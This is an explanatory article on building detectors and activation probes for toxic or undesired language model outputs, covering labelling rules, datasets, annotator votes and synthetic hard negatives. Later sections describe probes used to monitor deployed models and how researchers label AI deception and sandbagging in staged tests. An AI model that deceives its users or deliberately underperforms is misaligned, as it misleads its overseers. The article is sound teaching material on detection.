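# Building detectors for toxicity and other undesired language model outputs from labelled data

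## What a behaviour detector is and how one is built

A behaviour detector is a classifier that scores a piece of text, or a language model's processing of that text, for one undesired behaviour. The main example here is toxicity (roughly, rude or hostile language that drives people out of a discussion), but developers build detectors for harmful requests, deception and other behaviours in the same way. They fit the detector to labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Annotators, or another model, label each example as showing the behaviour or not, and a fitting procedure finds the classifier parameters that best reproduce those labels. Developers then use the detector to clean training data, screen requests and replies, measure how often a model misbehaves, or steer a model while it generates text.

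### From a labelling rule to an action

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a program crashes, and the developer samples two answers. One is an insult: "Because you are an idiot. Give up." The other is helpful: "Because the list is empty when the loop starts."

The developer first needs a labelling rule, the written instruction annotators use to decide whether an example shows the behaviour. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) asked crowd workers whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. They tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. At least ten people then labelled each of 115,737 comments. Under that rule, the insult counts as an attack on the person addressed. If nine of ten annotators mark it as an attack and none marks the helpful answer, the labels are 0.9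 and 0.

Training needs numbers, so the developer turns each text into a list of features, x. The simplest features are counts of words or of short runs of characters. Logistic regression, the simplest common detector, converts them into a score:

p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is a constant that shifts the total. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when z is zero, close to 1 when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative.

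Fitting means choosing w and b so that the scores come close to the labels. The gap is usually measured by cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] for an example with label y, which shrinks as p approaches y. Each small training step changes every weight in proportion to (y − p) times the feature. If all weights start at zero, both answers score 0.5. Training on the insult then raises the weight of "idiot", and training on the helpful answer lowers the weight of "loop". "Because" occurs in both, so the two changes to its weight roughly cancel. Over thousands of examples, the words that separate attacks from ordinary comments end up with large weights.

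With invented but plausible values of 4.1 for "idiot", 0.8 for "give up", −0.6 for "loop", zero for the other words and −3 for b, the insult gets a total of 1.9 and a score of 0.87. The helpful answer gets a total of −3.6 and a score of 0.03. The meaning of a score depends on the labels. Wulczyn and his co-authors note that a model fitted to the share of annotators who saw an attack predicts that share, while a model fitted to majority votes predicts the probability that a majority would see one.

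A threshold turns the score into a decision. At 0.425, the value the Wikipedia researchers chose, the detector flags the insult and passes the helpful answer. It also flags "The variable named idiot is never set", which scores 0.75 because word counts don't capture how the sentence uses "idiot". A harmless example like this, which resembles the undesired behaviour, is called a hard negative.

The developer decides separately whether to log a flagged reply for review, block it, or have the model rewrite it. Steering acts earlier, changing the model's next-token probabilities or its internal state during generation to make an insult less likely. The harm from a false alarm depends on the action. Logging a harmless reply wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, but blocking it takes an answer away from a user who did nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns users that the company's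 monitors for cyber misuse and unauthorised behaviour may sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

### Counting the errors

These rounded counts come from applying the rates that Wulczyn and colleagues published to a hypothetical sample of 100,000 random Wikipedia comments. The behaviour is personal attacks, and a comment counts as an attack if most annotators judged it to be one.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
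|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 567 | 337 | 904 |
| Not flagged | 333 | 98,763 | 99,096 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

The true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags (567 of 900, or 0.63). The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags (337 of 99,100, or 0.0034). Precision is the share of flagged comments that are attacks (567 of 904, or 0.63). The base rate is the share of all comments that are attacks, here 0.9 per cent.

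Precision and the true positive rate match here because the researchers chose the threshold for that purpose. They wanted to count attacks across all of Wikipedia, and at this threshold false flags and misses nearly cancel out, so the number of flags (904) is very close to the number of real attacks (900). A moderator who deletes whatever the detector flags would probably want a different threshold.

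Plain accuracy is nearly useless on data like this, because the detector is right on 99.3 per cent of the comments and a detector that never flags anything would be right on 99.1 per cent.

Precision also depends on the base rate. Among comments that Wikipedia users wrote around the time they were blocked, 16.9 per cent were attacks. If the detector's true and false positive rates stayed the same in that group, its precision would rise from 0.63 to about 0.97. A reported precision is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what mix of examples it was measured on.

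AUC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The logistic regression version of the Wikipedia detector reached 0.97 on a test set that drew half its comments from blocked users. A single annotator reached 0.89 at predicting the majority vote of ten others, and three annotators pooled reached 0.95. Even with a high AUC, the Wikipedia detector's flags are wrong more than a third of the time on ordinary comments, because AUC compares one attack with one harmless comment, whereas Wikipedia receives about 110 harmless comments for every attack.

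### Tokens, activations and probes

The detector described so far works on finished text from any author. When the author is a language model, a developer who runs the model can also use what the model computes while generating the text.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the reply. *ForeSight* (2026), a paper on predicting harmful replies early, writes the step as y_t ~ p(· | x, y_<t), meaning that the next token y_t is drawn from a distribution that depends on the prompt x and the tokens generated so far, y_<t. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce the insult on one run and the helpful answer on the next.

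The model computes the probabilities for the next token with a stack of layers. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. Each layer computes an update r(h) from the vector h and adds it, so h becomes h + r(h). The vector, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. The vectors at each layer are the model's activations, and the top layer's vector for the latest token determines the probabilities.

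A probe is a small classifier on those activations. The simplest kind is the same logistic regression with an activation vector h in place of the word counts: p = sigmoid(w·h + b). Each token in a text has its own vector, so the probe has to combine them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard linear probe that takes the vectors from one middle layer, computes w·h for each token, and averages the results. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations.

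*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes one way to build a toxicity detector. The researchers gave a model toxic prompts from a collection of online comments and had it generate replies of up to 64 tokens. For each of the model's 34 layers, they averaged the activations over the reply's tokens only. An existing toxicity classifier then scored each reply, and those scoring 0.5 or more became positive examples for the logistic regression. Because the labels came from this classifier rather than from people, the probe learns to reproduce them even where the classifier was wrong.

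Activations could in principle help a detector tell an insult from a line about a variable named "idiot". The vector for that token depends on the words before it, so it can differ between the two, while the number of times the word appears is the same in both. A probe's developer has to test whether it uses that difference or simply responds to the word.

### From comment moderation to monitoring models

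The Wikipedia study was a collaboration between the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The researchers used their classifier to score 63 million comments, far more than they could have paid people to label. The same collaboration led to Perspective API, a free service launched by Jigsaw in 2017 that returned a toxicity score for any short text. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical history published ahead of the service's closure at the end of 2026.

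Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that Perspective was meant to protect people in conversation with each other, and that developers of language models found that it could also be used on model outputs. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) did much to establish that use with *RealToxicityPrompts*, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from web text. A researcher has a model continue each opening, and Perspective scores the continuations. In a check of 100 human-written texts and 100 from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Perspective agreed with the researchers' own judgments on 88 per cent of the human-written texts but only 80 per cent of GPT-2's. The sample was small, but the correlation with their judgments also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65.

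Probes have a separate origin. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to each layer of image-recognition networks to understand and debug the networks, not to block their outputs. They compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without changing what they measure.

By 2026, AI developers were using probes as safeguards. Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini, Google's main language model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers on activations that run at every token a model samples and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. These deployments are evidence that probes are practical at scale, but they target cyber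 misuse and unauthorised actions by the model itself, so they don't show how well a probe for toxicity works.

### Request, reply and internal state

"Detecting toxicity in a language model" can mean detecting toxic requests, detecting toxic replies, or predicting a toxic reply before it begins, and many studies measure only one of these. The question about the crashing program is harmless, so a detector for toxic requests should not flag it, whichever answer follows. A detector for toxic replies should flag the insult. A probe on the activations just before the reply begins gives both runs the same score, because the model has processed the same question and its activations are the same. Such a probe can at most estimate how likely a toxic reply is.

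A non-toxic prompt can still lead to a toxic reply. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations per prompt from each of five language models. For prompts that Perspective rated non-toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation ranged from 44 to 60 per cent, depending on the model. A filter on requests would have let all of those prompts through. *WildGuard* (2024), an open moderation tool, also treats detecting refusals as a separate task, since a harmless reply may be either a refusal or a harmless answer.

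With probes there are two choices to keep apart, where the activations come from and what the label describes. Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Probing*, tested all four combinations for toxicity on more than 20 language models:

| Scenario | Activations taken from | Toxicity the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the prompt | of the prompt |
| Forward | the reply | of the prompt |
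| Output | the reply | of the reply |
| Backward | the prompt | of the worst of 25 sampled replies |

Only the "Backward" probe predicts what the model is about to do. In the study, models whose activations carried more information about the prompt's toxicity tended to produce less toxic text, so a strong "Input" result does not suggest that a model will produce toxic text.

A probe's training labels determine what it measures, however early it runs. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) fits logistic regression to activations from before the first reply token and treats the output as the probability that the prompt will lead to a harmful reply. That interpretation is correct only if the training labels describe replies. If they describe prompts, the same formula on the same activations gives a detector of harmful requests. In *ForeSight*, the model finishes each reply, an external evaluator labels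 the reply as harmful or not, and the predictor learns to match that label from the activations after the first token. Even this predictor can't distinguish some replies. Both answers about the crashing program could start with the token "Because", and the model's activations up to that point would be the same for both.

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) found that activations on the prompt alone could be used to predict refusals, successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and formatting failures, but that longer outputs were harder to predict. A detector can instead keep scoring as the model writes its reply. The probe in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives separate scores at every token for the risk in the user's query and the safety of the reply so far, so it can flag an insult that appears a few words into the answer to a harmless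 question.

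## Defining the behaviour through labelled examples

Jigsaw published one definition of toxicity for Perspective API and gave a different one to the annotators who labelled its training data. Under the public definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make people leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme required only one of these conditions, so annotators could mark a comment as toxic either because it was rude or because they expected it to drive people away.

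On a programming forum, one regular might tell another, "You muppet, you forgot the colon again", which is rude but drives nobody away because both find it funny. A newcomer might politely post a long explanation that everybody has read before, and drive people away. Neither comment is toxic under the public definition, but annotators following the scheme could mark both.

A detector trained on such labels learns to give both comments a high score. The labels are the only place where anyone's idea of toxicity enters the training, so the wording on a website has no effect on the weights. Jigsaw left most of its annotation process undocumented, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of Perspective's labels the difference changed. Even so, a user who reads a high score as "this will make people leave" may be reading a comment that is merely rude.

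### From concept to measurement

Hartmann and colleagues analyse the problem using terms from social science measurement. Researchers start with a concept, a broad idea that people may disagree about, such as toxicity. They turn it into a construct, an explicit statement of what they want to measure. Then they build an instrument. For a detector, the instrument includes the labelling rule, the annotators and the fitted classifier.

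Perspective had trouble at both steps. The construct ties toxicity to people leaving a discussion, and the evidence for that link is mixed. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them, and an observational study in which toxic Twitter conversations grew larger reply trees than other conversations. Toxic comments may still push some people out of a discussion, but these results suggest that the effect depends on the reader, and an annotator who sees only the text has to guess who the readers are. Jigsaw swapped "and" for "or" at the next step, when it turned the construct into instructions.

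Testing on more labels from the same annotators can't expose either fault. A high AUC on held-out examples labelled under the same scheme is evidence that the detector reproduces the scheme, whether or not the scheme fits the definition.

A loosely defined construct also makes it easy to confuse toxicity with related concepts such as hate speech, which targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. "You are an idiot" is toxic but isn't hate speech, while a calm claim that some ethnic group is born less intelligent is hate speech even though it contains no rude word. Hartmann and colleagues examined 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Some used the toxicity score as intended, to measure toxic language. Others used a narrower Perspective score, such as "identity attack", as a stand-in for hate speech and usually acknowledged that the two differ. The worst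 papers used the toxicity score to report findings about hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning that these differ from toxicity.

One study they cite measured the mismatch for incivility. It compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of political incivility, and the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, so 1 is perfect.) Part of that failure could come from a weak detector and part from using a toxicity detector to find something else, but it isn't possible to tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

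### The labelling rule and its categories

Civil Comments, one of the largest public toxicity datasets, consists of about 1.8 million comments from a platform that hosted discussions for news sites and closed in 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how crowd workers labelled the comments under Perspective's guidelines. The workers chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and answered further questions about subtypes of toxicity.

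The developer also has to decide how to count "Hard to Say" answers. Suppose ten people rate a comment, and four choose a toxic option, two choose "Hard to Say" and four choose "Not Toxic". The toxic share is 0.4 if the unsure answers count as "no", 0.5 if the developer drops them, and 0.6 if they count as "yes". With a cut-off of 0.5, that choice determines whether the comment becomes a positive example.

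Categories need to be defined with the same care. Perspective offers separate scores for threats, insults, profanity, identity attacks and severe toxicity, but Jigsaw gives each only a one-sentence definition and doesn't explain how they relate to toxicity as a whole. Developers who reuse the labels then have to draw the boundaries themselves. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) took a set of Wikipedia comments with six labels and treated a comment as positive if it had any of them. Under that rule, a comment that swears happily about good news could become a positive example for a cyberbullying detector. The set has 12,140 comments labelled "obscene" but only 689 labelled "threat", so a developer who wants a detector for threats has few positive examples to train it on.

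For text that a language model wrote, the rule should also specify whether annotators judge it as the words of an AI system or of a person. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) asked annotators separately how harmful each machine-written statement would be if an AI system had written it and how harmful it would be if a person had. They expected that readers might hold the two to different standards. A developer who reuses labels from comment moderation adopts the standard for people by default.

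Annotators usually find the gaps in a rule by applying it. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled requests that users had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. In a trial, four of the researchers labelled the same 720 requests and found some that looked harmless but were meant to trick the chatbot into producing toxic text. They added a "jailbreaking" label for these requests, which count as toxic in the dataset. Perspective's public definition of toxicity doesn't cover them because they are unlikely to make anyone leave a discussion, so a detector trained on this data learns a different meaning of toxicity.

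In the trial the annotators agreed 96.11 per cent of the time, but much of that agreement could arise by chance because only 7.22 per cent of the requests were toxic. Two people who each marked 7.22 per cent of the requests at random would agree on 86.6 per cent of them, nearly always on "not toxic". If the reported figure is agreement between pairs of annotators, it is about 71 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That is decent for a subjective judgment, but leaves a fair number of disputed cases among the few toxic requests.

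A developer using a guard model can change the policy at run time instead of relabelling a dataset, but someone still has to write the policy and check it against labelled examples.

### What receives a label, and how much the annotator sees

A label can apply to a sentence, a whole reply, an exchange of several messages or a single token, and a label for one unit may be wrong for another. *RealToxicityPrompts* took 25,000 web sentences from each of four equal ranges of Perspective's toxicity score, so half of the sentences scored 0.5 or more. It then split every sentence in two and scored the halves separately. Only about 22 per cent of the opening halves scored 0.5 or more. The scores of the two halves were slightly anti-correlated (r = −0.08), which suggests that the toxic part usually sits in one half. A developer who copied each sentence's label onto its opening would have trained a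 detector on thousands of harmless openings labelled as toxic.

A developer who labels individual tokens also has to decide which tokens in a reply count as positive examples. An annotator would probably mark the whole reply "Because you are an idiot. Give up." as an insult. If the developer gives every token that label, "Because" becomes a positive example, even though a helpful answer could start with the same word. The developer could instead mark tokens as positive only from "idiot" onwards. This suits a detector meant to stop a reply partway through, but annotation takes longer because annotators have to mark positions as well as replies.

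Some behaviours only appear over a whole conversation. Kramár and colleagues, who built Gemini's probes for detecting cyber misuse, include training conversations that open with innocent or ambiguous questions about security and turn malicious over several messages. Annotators would find nothing wrong with the early messages if they judged each one separately. The training data also contains conversations that develop in a similar way but stay harmless, so that the detector doesn't learn to flag every long discussion of security. ToxicChat contains only the first message of each conversation, so a detector can't learn this pattern from it.

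Context matters even when the unit is a single message. Perspective scores a short text without information about its sender, its target or the surrounding messages, so a joke between friends gets the same score as the same words from a hostile stranger. Hartmann and colleagues list counterspeech (replies that argue against hateful posts) among the cases that Perspective gets wrong for lack of context. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit missing from its published documentation. A human reader could therefore label a long comment toxic because of an insult at the end that Perspective never scored.

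A sensible default is to show annotators the same material that the detector receives. If they see more, some labels will depend on information that can't be recovered from the detector's input, and those labels act as noise in training. Annotators who see less may mislabel examples that the detector has enough information to classify correctly.

Giving a classifier more text doesn't help with every label. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a user's request to a chatbot was toxic. Training on the request alone gave an F1 score of 72.1 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for the chatbot's reply alone and 72.6 per cent for both. Adding the reply barely helped because the label described the request.

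### People or models as annotators

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and reading toxic text for hours is unpleasant. Many datasets therefore take some or all of their labels from a model. Every toxicity label in *RealToxicityPrompts* is a Perspective score, so a detector trained on it inherits Perspective's definition of toxicity, which covers comments that are rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

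Lin and colleagues used Perspective more cautiously, to filter out easy cases. They treated every request scoring below about 0.037 as non-toxic without labelling it by hand, which removed 4,668 of the 7,599 requests in the first batch. Two people labelled each remaining request, the group discussed all conflicts until they agreed, and they used GPT-4 to check the requests labelled non-toxic for misses. In the trial, the Perspective filter had dropped only one of 48 toxic requests. But with so few toxic examples, the true miss rate could be several times higher. The misses will all be toxic requests that Perspective scores very low, and disguised requests may well be among them.

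Researchers sometimes want model labels because a model can label any number of new examples consistently. *BeaverTails* (2023) is a dataset of prompts and replies in which people judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) took 10,000 examples from it and replaced the human preferences with those of two models trained on the full dataset. The researchers could then use the same two models to grade their own systems. This keeps the experiment clean, but the grades show how closely a system imitates the labelling models, not whether people would agree.

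Other labels come from the way an example was made. In ToxiGen, a statement counts as toxic if the prompt that produced it contained toxic examples. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini hide known attack requests inside stories and kept the label "attack" for the stories. Rewriting can remove the harmful part and leave a harmless story labelled as an attack, so they had another model check whether the reply to each story was harmful.

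### Combining the votes

Suppose two of five annotators call the comment "Nice of you to finally open the manual" toxic and three don't. The developer has to turn the five votes into one label, and that choice changes what the detector learns. The right-hand column gives the label minus the detector's score (y − p), which sets the direction and size of the first training step when the detector starts from a score of 0.5.

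| Way of combining | Label y | y − p at a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | −0.5 |
| Any vote | 1 | +0.5 |
| Soft label (share of votes) | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Under majority vote, training pushes the score for this comment down towards 0, as if all five had found it harmless. Under any-vote, training pushes it up towards 1, as if all five had objected. With the soft label, the cross-entropy is −[0.4 log p + 0.6 log(1 − p)], where p is the score. This is smallest at p = 0.4, so training pushes the score towards 0.4.

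Any-vote finds more subtle cases than majority vote but also collects more mistakes. If each of five annotators has a 5 per cent chance of marking a harmless comment by accident, independently of the others, 23 per cent of harmless comments get at least one vote, but only about 0.1 per cent get three or more. If 40 per cent of people recognise a coded insult, any-vote with five annotators catches it 92 per cent of the time and majority vote only 32 per cent. Any-vote also flags more comments as annotators are added. With ten annotators, 40 per cent of harmless comments would get at least one accidental vote. It therefore works poorly on data where some comments had many more annotators than others.

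In Civil Comments, several people rated each comment. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports ten raters per comment and more than 100 for some, while *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* reports three to ten on average and sometimes up to a thousand. The published label is a soft label, the share of raters who found the comment toxic, and this estimate has sampling error. If 40 per cent of all possible raters would object to a comment, the share among five raters has a standard error of about 0.22, and the share among 100 has one of about 0.05.

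Many users of the data then discard the shares. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) labels every comment at 0.5 or above "toxic" and the rest "non-toxic". This works well for clear cases, such as "Who would read a book by a woman." (0.83) and a question about why someone assumed the nurses in a story were women (0). But it gives a comment that split its raters evenly the same label as one that all of them found toxic. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* used a different rule on the same source. It kept each of six subtype labels if at least half the raters chose it, and counted the comment as positive if at least one label was kept. Two detectors trained on Civil Comments may therefore have learned from different labels.

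Soft labels also lose information, because a share of 0.4 could mean that everybody was unsure or that two groups held firm and opposite views. Researchers need the individual votes to tell these apart. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) sent 25,500 of the Civil Comments texts to new annotators and published all 382,500 judgments, an average of 15 per comment. DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, contains separate safety ratings from many people for each chatbot conversation. It also includes information about who the raters are, since annotators' identities and beliefs can affect what they mark.

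*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) uses such data to train a model that predicts how each annotator would label a new example, rather than predicting a single label. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as how many members should belong to the group a comment is about, and the system decides from the predicted votes of annotators who fit. Suppose the two people who objected to the comment about the manual were beginners and the other three were experts. If the model predicts that other beginners would also object and other experts would not, a jury of three beginners and two experts would call the comment toxic by 3 to 2.

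With this approach, the developer has to choose the mix of annotators and can defend that choice, whereas with majority voting the mix depends on who happened to take the work. The approach doesn't settle which jury is right, and it requires the developer to keep track of annotators and collect enough votes from each to predict that annotator's next vote. Hartmann and colleagues argue similarly that any successor to Perspective should report how much people agree and document disagreements between groups instead of averaging them away.

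### The main datasets

The datasets that developers use most differ on nearly every choice so far.

| Dataset | Text | Size | Where the toxicity label comes from | Share toxic | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | human comments on news | 1,804,875 | share of crowd raters | 8.00% | Borkan and colleagues |
| RealToxicityPrompts | openings of human-written web sentences | about 99,000 | Perspective score | 22% | Gehman and colleagues |
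| ToxiGen | statements by GPT-3 about 13 minority groups | 274,186 | the prompt that produced the statement | 50.1% | Hartvigsen and colleagues |
| ToxicChat | human requests to a chatbot | 10,166 | researchers, after a Perspective filter | 7.10% | Lin and colleagues |

None of these four datasets labels a chatbot's replies. Civil Comments contains only human comments. *RealToxicityPrompts* supplies the openings but not a model's continuations. A model generated the statements in ToxiGen, but not as replies to anyone. ToxicChat includes Vicuna's replies, but its labels describe the requests.

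Developers turn to other collections for labelled replies. The prompts in BeaverTails come from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers), and annotators judged each prompt and reply together. WildGuardMix, the data behind the *WildGuard* moderation tool, labels whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. Aegis 2.0, from Nvidia, contains exchanges between users and models that annotators sorted by type of hazard. All three cover a much wider range of harm than toxicity. Their "unsafe" label includes a polite, clear recipe for a poison and may exclude a rude but harmless answer, so a developer who wants a detector for insulting replies can't use it unchanged.

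The shares in the table mostly reflect how people collected the data. Gehman and colleagues oversampled toxic sentences because toxicity is rare in ordinary web text. Hartvigsen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for roughly equal numbers of toxic and benign statements. ToxicChat's share is closer to a real base rate, but only for the users of one demo over two weeks in spring 2023. None of the four figures estimates how often a current chatbot insults its users.

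Lin and colleagues tested how much the choice of training dataset matters. They trained the same small language model, RoBERTa, as a classifier on different datasets, tested each version on ToxicChat requests that people had labelled, and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Training data | Precision | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's comment data | 57.1% | 19.0% |
| ToxiGen | 20.4% | 61.3% |
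| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% |
| Six earlier datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

The version trained on Jigsaw's comments missed four out of five toxic requests. The version trained on *RealToxicityPrompts* found almost as many as the one trained on ToxicChat, but nearly two thirds of its flags were wrong. Pooling six datasets gave a worse F1 than *RealToxicityPrompts* alone (42.7 against 47.7 per cent), so adding examples collected under other rules didn't make up for the mismatch. Perspective, at the recommended threshold of 0.7, found 2.7 per cent of the toxic requests.

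Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between chatbot requests and social media posts. That difference probably explains a large part of it, but the labelling rules also differ. The version trained on ToxicChat had the advantage of learning from labels made by the same researchers who labelled the test set. Relabelling some of the older comments under the ToxicChat rule would separate the two effects.

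### Synthetic examples and hard negatives

Collected data tends to be full of obvious cases. People search for toxic text with keywords, so the positive examples contain slurs and swearwords, and the negative examples rarely cover the same subjects. A detector can then score well by spotting those words. Developers fix this by adding hard negatives and subtle positives, and increasingly they have a language model write both.

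Hartvigsen and colleagues collected 20 to 50 example sentences for each of 13 minority groups, some benign and some toxic, and gave GPT-3 a selection so that it would write more of the same kind. Each group appears in about as many toxic generated statements as benign ones, so the mention of a group doesn't predict the label. Over 98 per cent of the generated statements contain no profanity or slurs.

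For 14,174 of the statements they went further and set a toxicity classifier against the generator. At each step, the method scores a possible next word by

0.5 · log p_LM + 0.5 · log p_CLF

where p_LM is GPT-3's probability for the word and p_CLF is the probability that the classifier assigns to a chosen class for the text so far. To make hard negatives, they gave GPT-3 benign examples and chose the class "toxic". GPT-3 keeps the text close to the benign examples while the classifier term selects wording that the classifier mistakes for toxicity. Swapping the two gives toxic statements that the classifier passes.

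The weakness is that a statement keeps the label of its prompt even when that label is wrong. Steering a toxic prompt towards the class "benign" can produce a benign statement, and Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes detoxifies the output. They had people check a sample of 792 statements. Annotators called 94.5 per cent of the examples labelled toxic hate speech, so most labels held up, but the labels of the other 270,000 or so statements rest on the prompts alone.

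McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, give an unusually full account of building a training set from nothing. They wanted a probe for "high-stakes" interactions, where a language model's output could have serious consequences in the real world. This is a property of a situation and not a fault in anyone's behaviour, but the method would work for toxicity as well. When they simply asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it leaned on a few telltale words. So they built the data in stages:

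1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given subject, type of user and kind of impact. In one pair, a class finds that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and another class is losing interest in its compost bin.
2. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote two messages that somebody in those situations might send. Both had to have the same tone, language, format and approximate length, and to be as similar as the situations allowed. The teacher with the compost bin sounds as anxious as the people living near the plant.
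3. GPT-4o rated each message from 1 to 10 for its stakes and for its own confidence. The researchers dropped messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. Scores of 1 to 3 became "low" and 8 to 10 became "high".
4. They trained a bag-of-words classifier, which sees only how often each word occurs, and used it to find and remove examples that single words gave away.

About 8,000 examples remained, in English, French, German and Hindi. Many of the low-stakes ones are good hard negatives, such as a furious message about friends who can't decide where to have dinner.

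The bag-of-words classifier reached 88.9 per cent accuracy on the training data. Its strongest signs of high stakes included "crisis" and "emergency", and those of low stakes included "minor" and "whiskers". So word choice alone predicted most of the labels, even with paired situations and matched tone. The filter reduced this problem but did not remove it, and in a later summary McKenzie and colleagues report that the finished probe still flagged "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit".

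GPT-4o's labelling instruction was to analyse whether the situation is high-stakes, using its "prior knowledge". This barely defines the construct, so the probe learned GPT-4o's own notion of high stakes. As a check, the researchers rated 20 examples from each of six test datasets themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o's label 86.7 per cent of the time and with each other 77.6 per cent of the time. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the samples were so small that the two confidence intervals overlap, and GPT-4o had already removed the cases it found ambiguous from those test sets too. On a set of multilingual prompts that often depend on cultural knowledge, the raters agreed with each other only 58 per cent of the time.

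The probe's AUC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and about 0.92 on average across the six external datasets. Some of the drop came from messages that had to be judged in context, which the synthetic messages didn't require. Quoting a share price is routine in most conversations, but it is high-stakes when the model is supplying live data to a trading firm, and the probe missed many cases like that. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the average AUC from 0.91 to 0.94 on the datasets where the researchers could try it. A small set of real examples seems worth labelling even when a model can write thousands of synthetic ones.

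Developers may need experts to choose and label hard negatives in specialised fields. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity specialists curate and label their single-message examples. The hard negatives include requests to check code for weaknesses and a request to explain how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. When prompted to act as the detector, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary short prompts and 14 per cent of the hard negatives. A developer who measured false positives only on ordinary traffic would have missed nearly all of this problem. XSTest and OR-Bench, two public sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, also test for this kind of false positive.

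### When the text does not reveal the behaviour

An annotator can recognise an insult by reading it, but some other behaviours, such as making false claims, cannot be identified from the text alone. Suppose a model explains why a program crashed by saying, "Because the list is empty when the loop starts." If the list in fact has three items, the answer is false, but the annotator has to run the program or look at the data to find out. A labelling rule for false claims therefore has to name a source of truth, and errors in that source will lead to wrong labels. Labels can also go out of date when the facts change.

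Labelling deception requires more than that. If the model had nothing to indicate that the list was full, the false answer is a mistake. If it had a log showing three items but still gave the false answer because the user had pressed it to blame the list, most people would call the answer a lie. To label it as a lie, a researcher has to know what the model would have answered without the pressure.

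Researchers therefore stage situations in which they control the facts. The MASK benchmark asks a model a neutral question to find out what it gives as true, then pressures it to say otherwise. The label depends on whether the answer changes from true to false. In another dataset, AI Audit, a model deals with an auditor after a possible breach of the rules, and it counts as deceptive if it doesn't disclose the breach. An annotator has to know about the breach to notice that the model left it out.

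These setups don't all produce the same behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes in five collections of staged situations and compared the ratings with how deceptively Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, behaved in them. Deception rose with the stakes in two collections, one of them about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Deception had no clear relation to the stakes in MASK or in a set of role-playing scenarios. In AI Audit it fell as the stakes rose, perhaps because the model was more likely to report a serious breach than a trivial one. McKenzie and colleagues call these results very unclear, but they are still a reason to doubt that a detector trained on "deception" labels from one staged setup will work in another.

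The staging can also be correlated with the labels. In MASK, the stakes rating correlated much more strongly with whether a prompt applied pressure than with whether the model then lied. If a developer takes all the deceptive examples from pressured prompts and all the honest ones from neutral prompts, a detector can separate them by recognising pressure. The hard negatives for deception are honest answers that the model gave under the same pressure.

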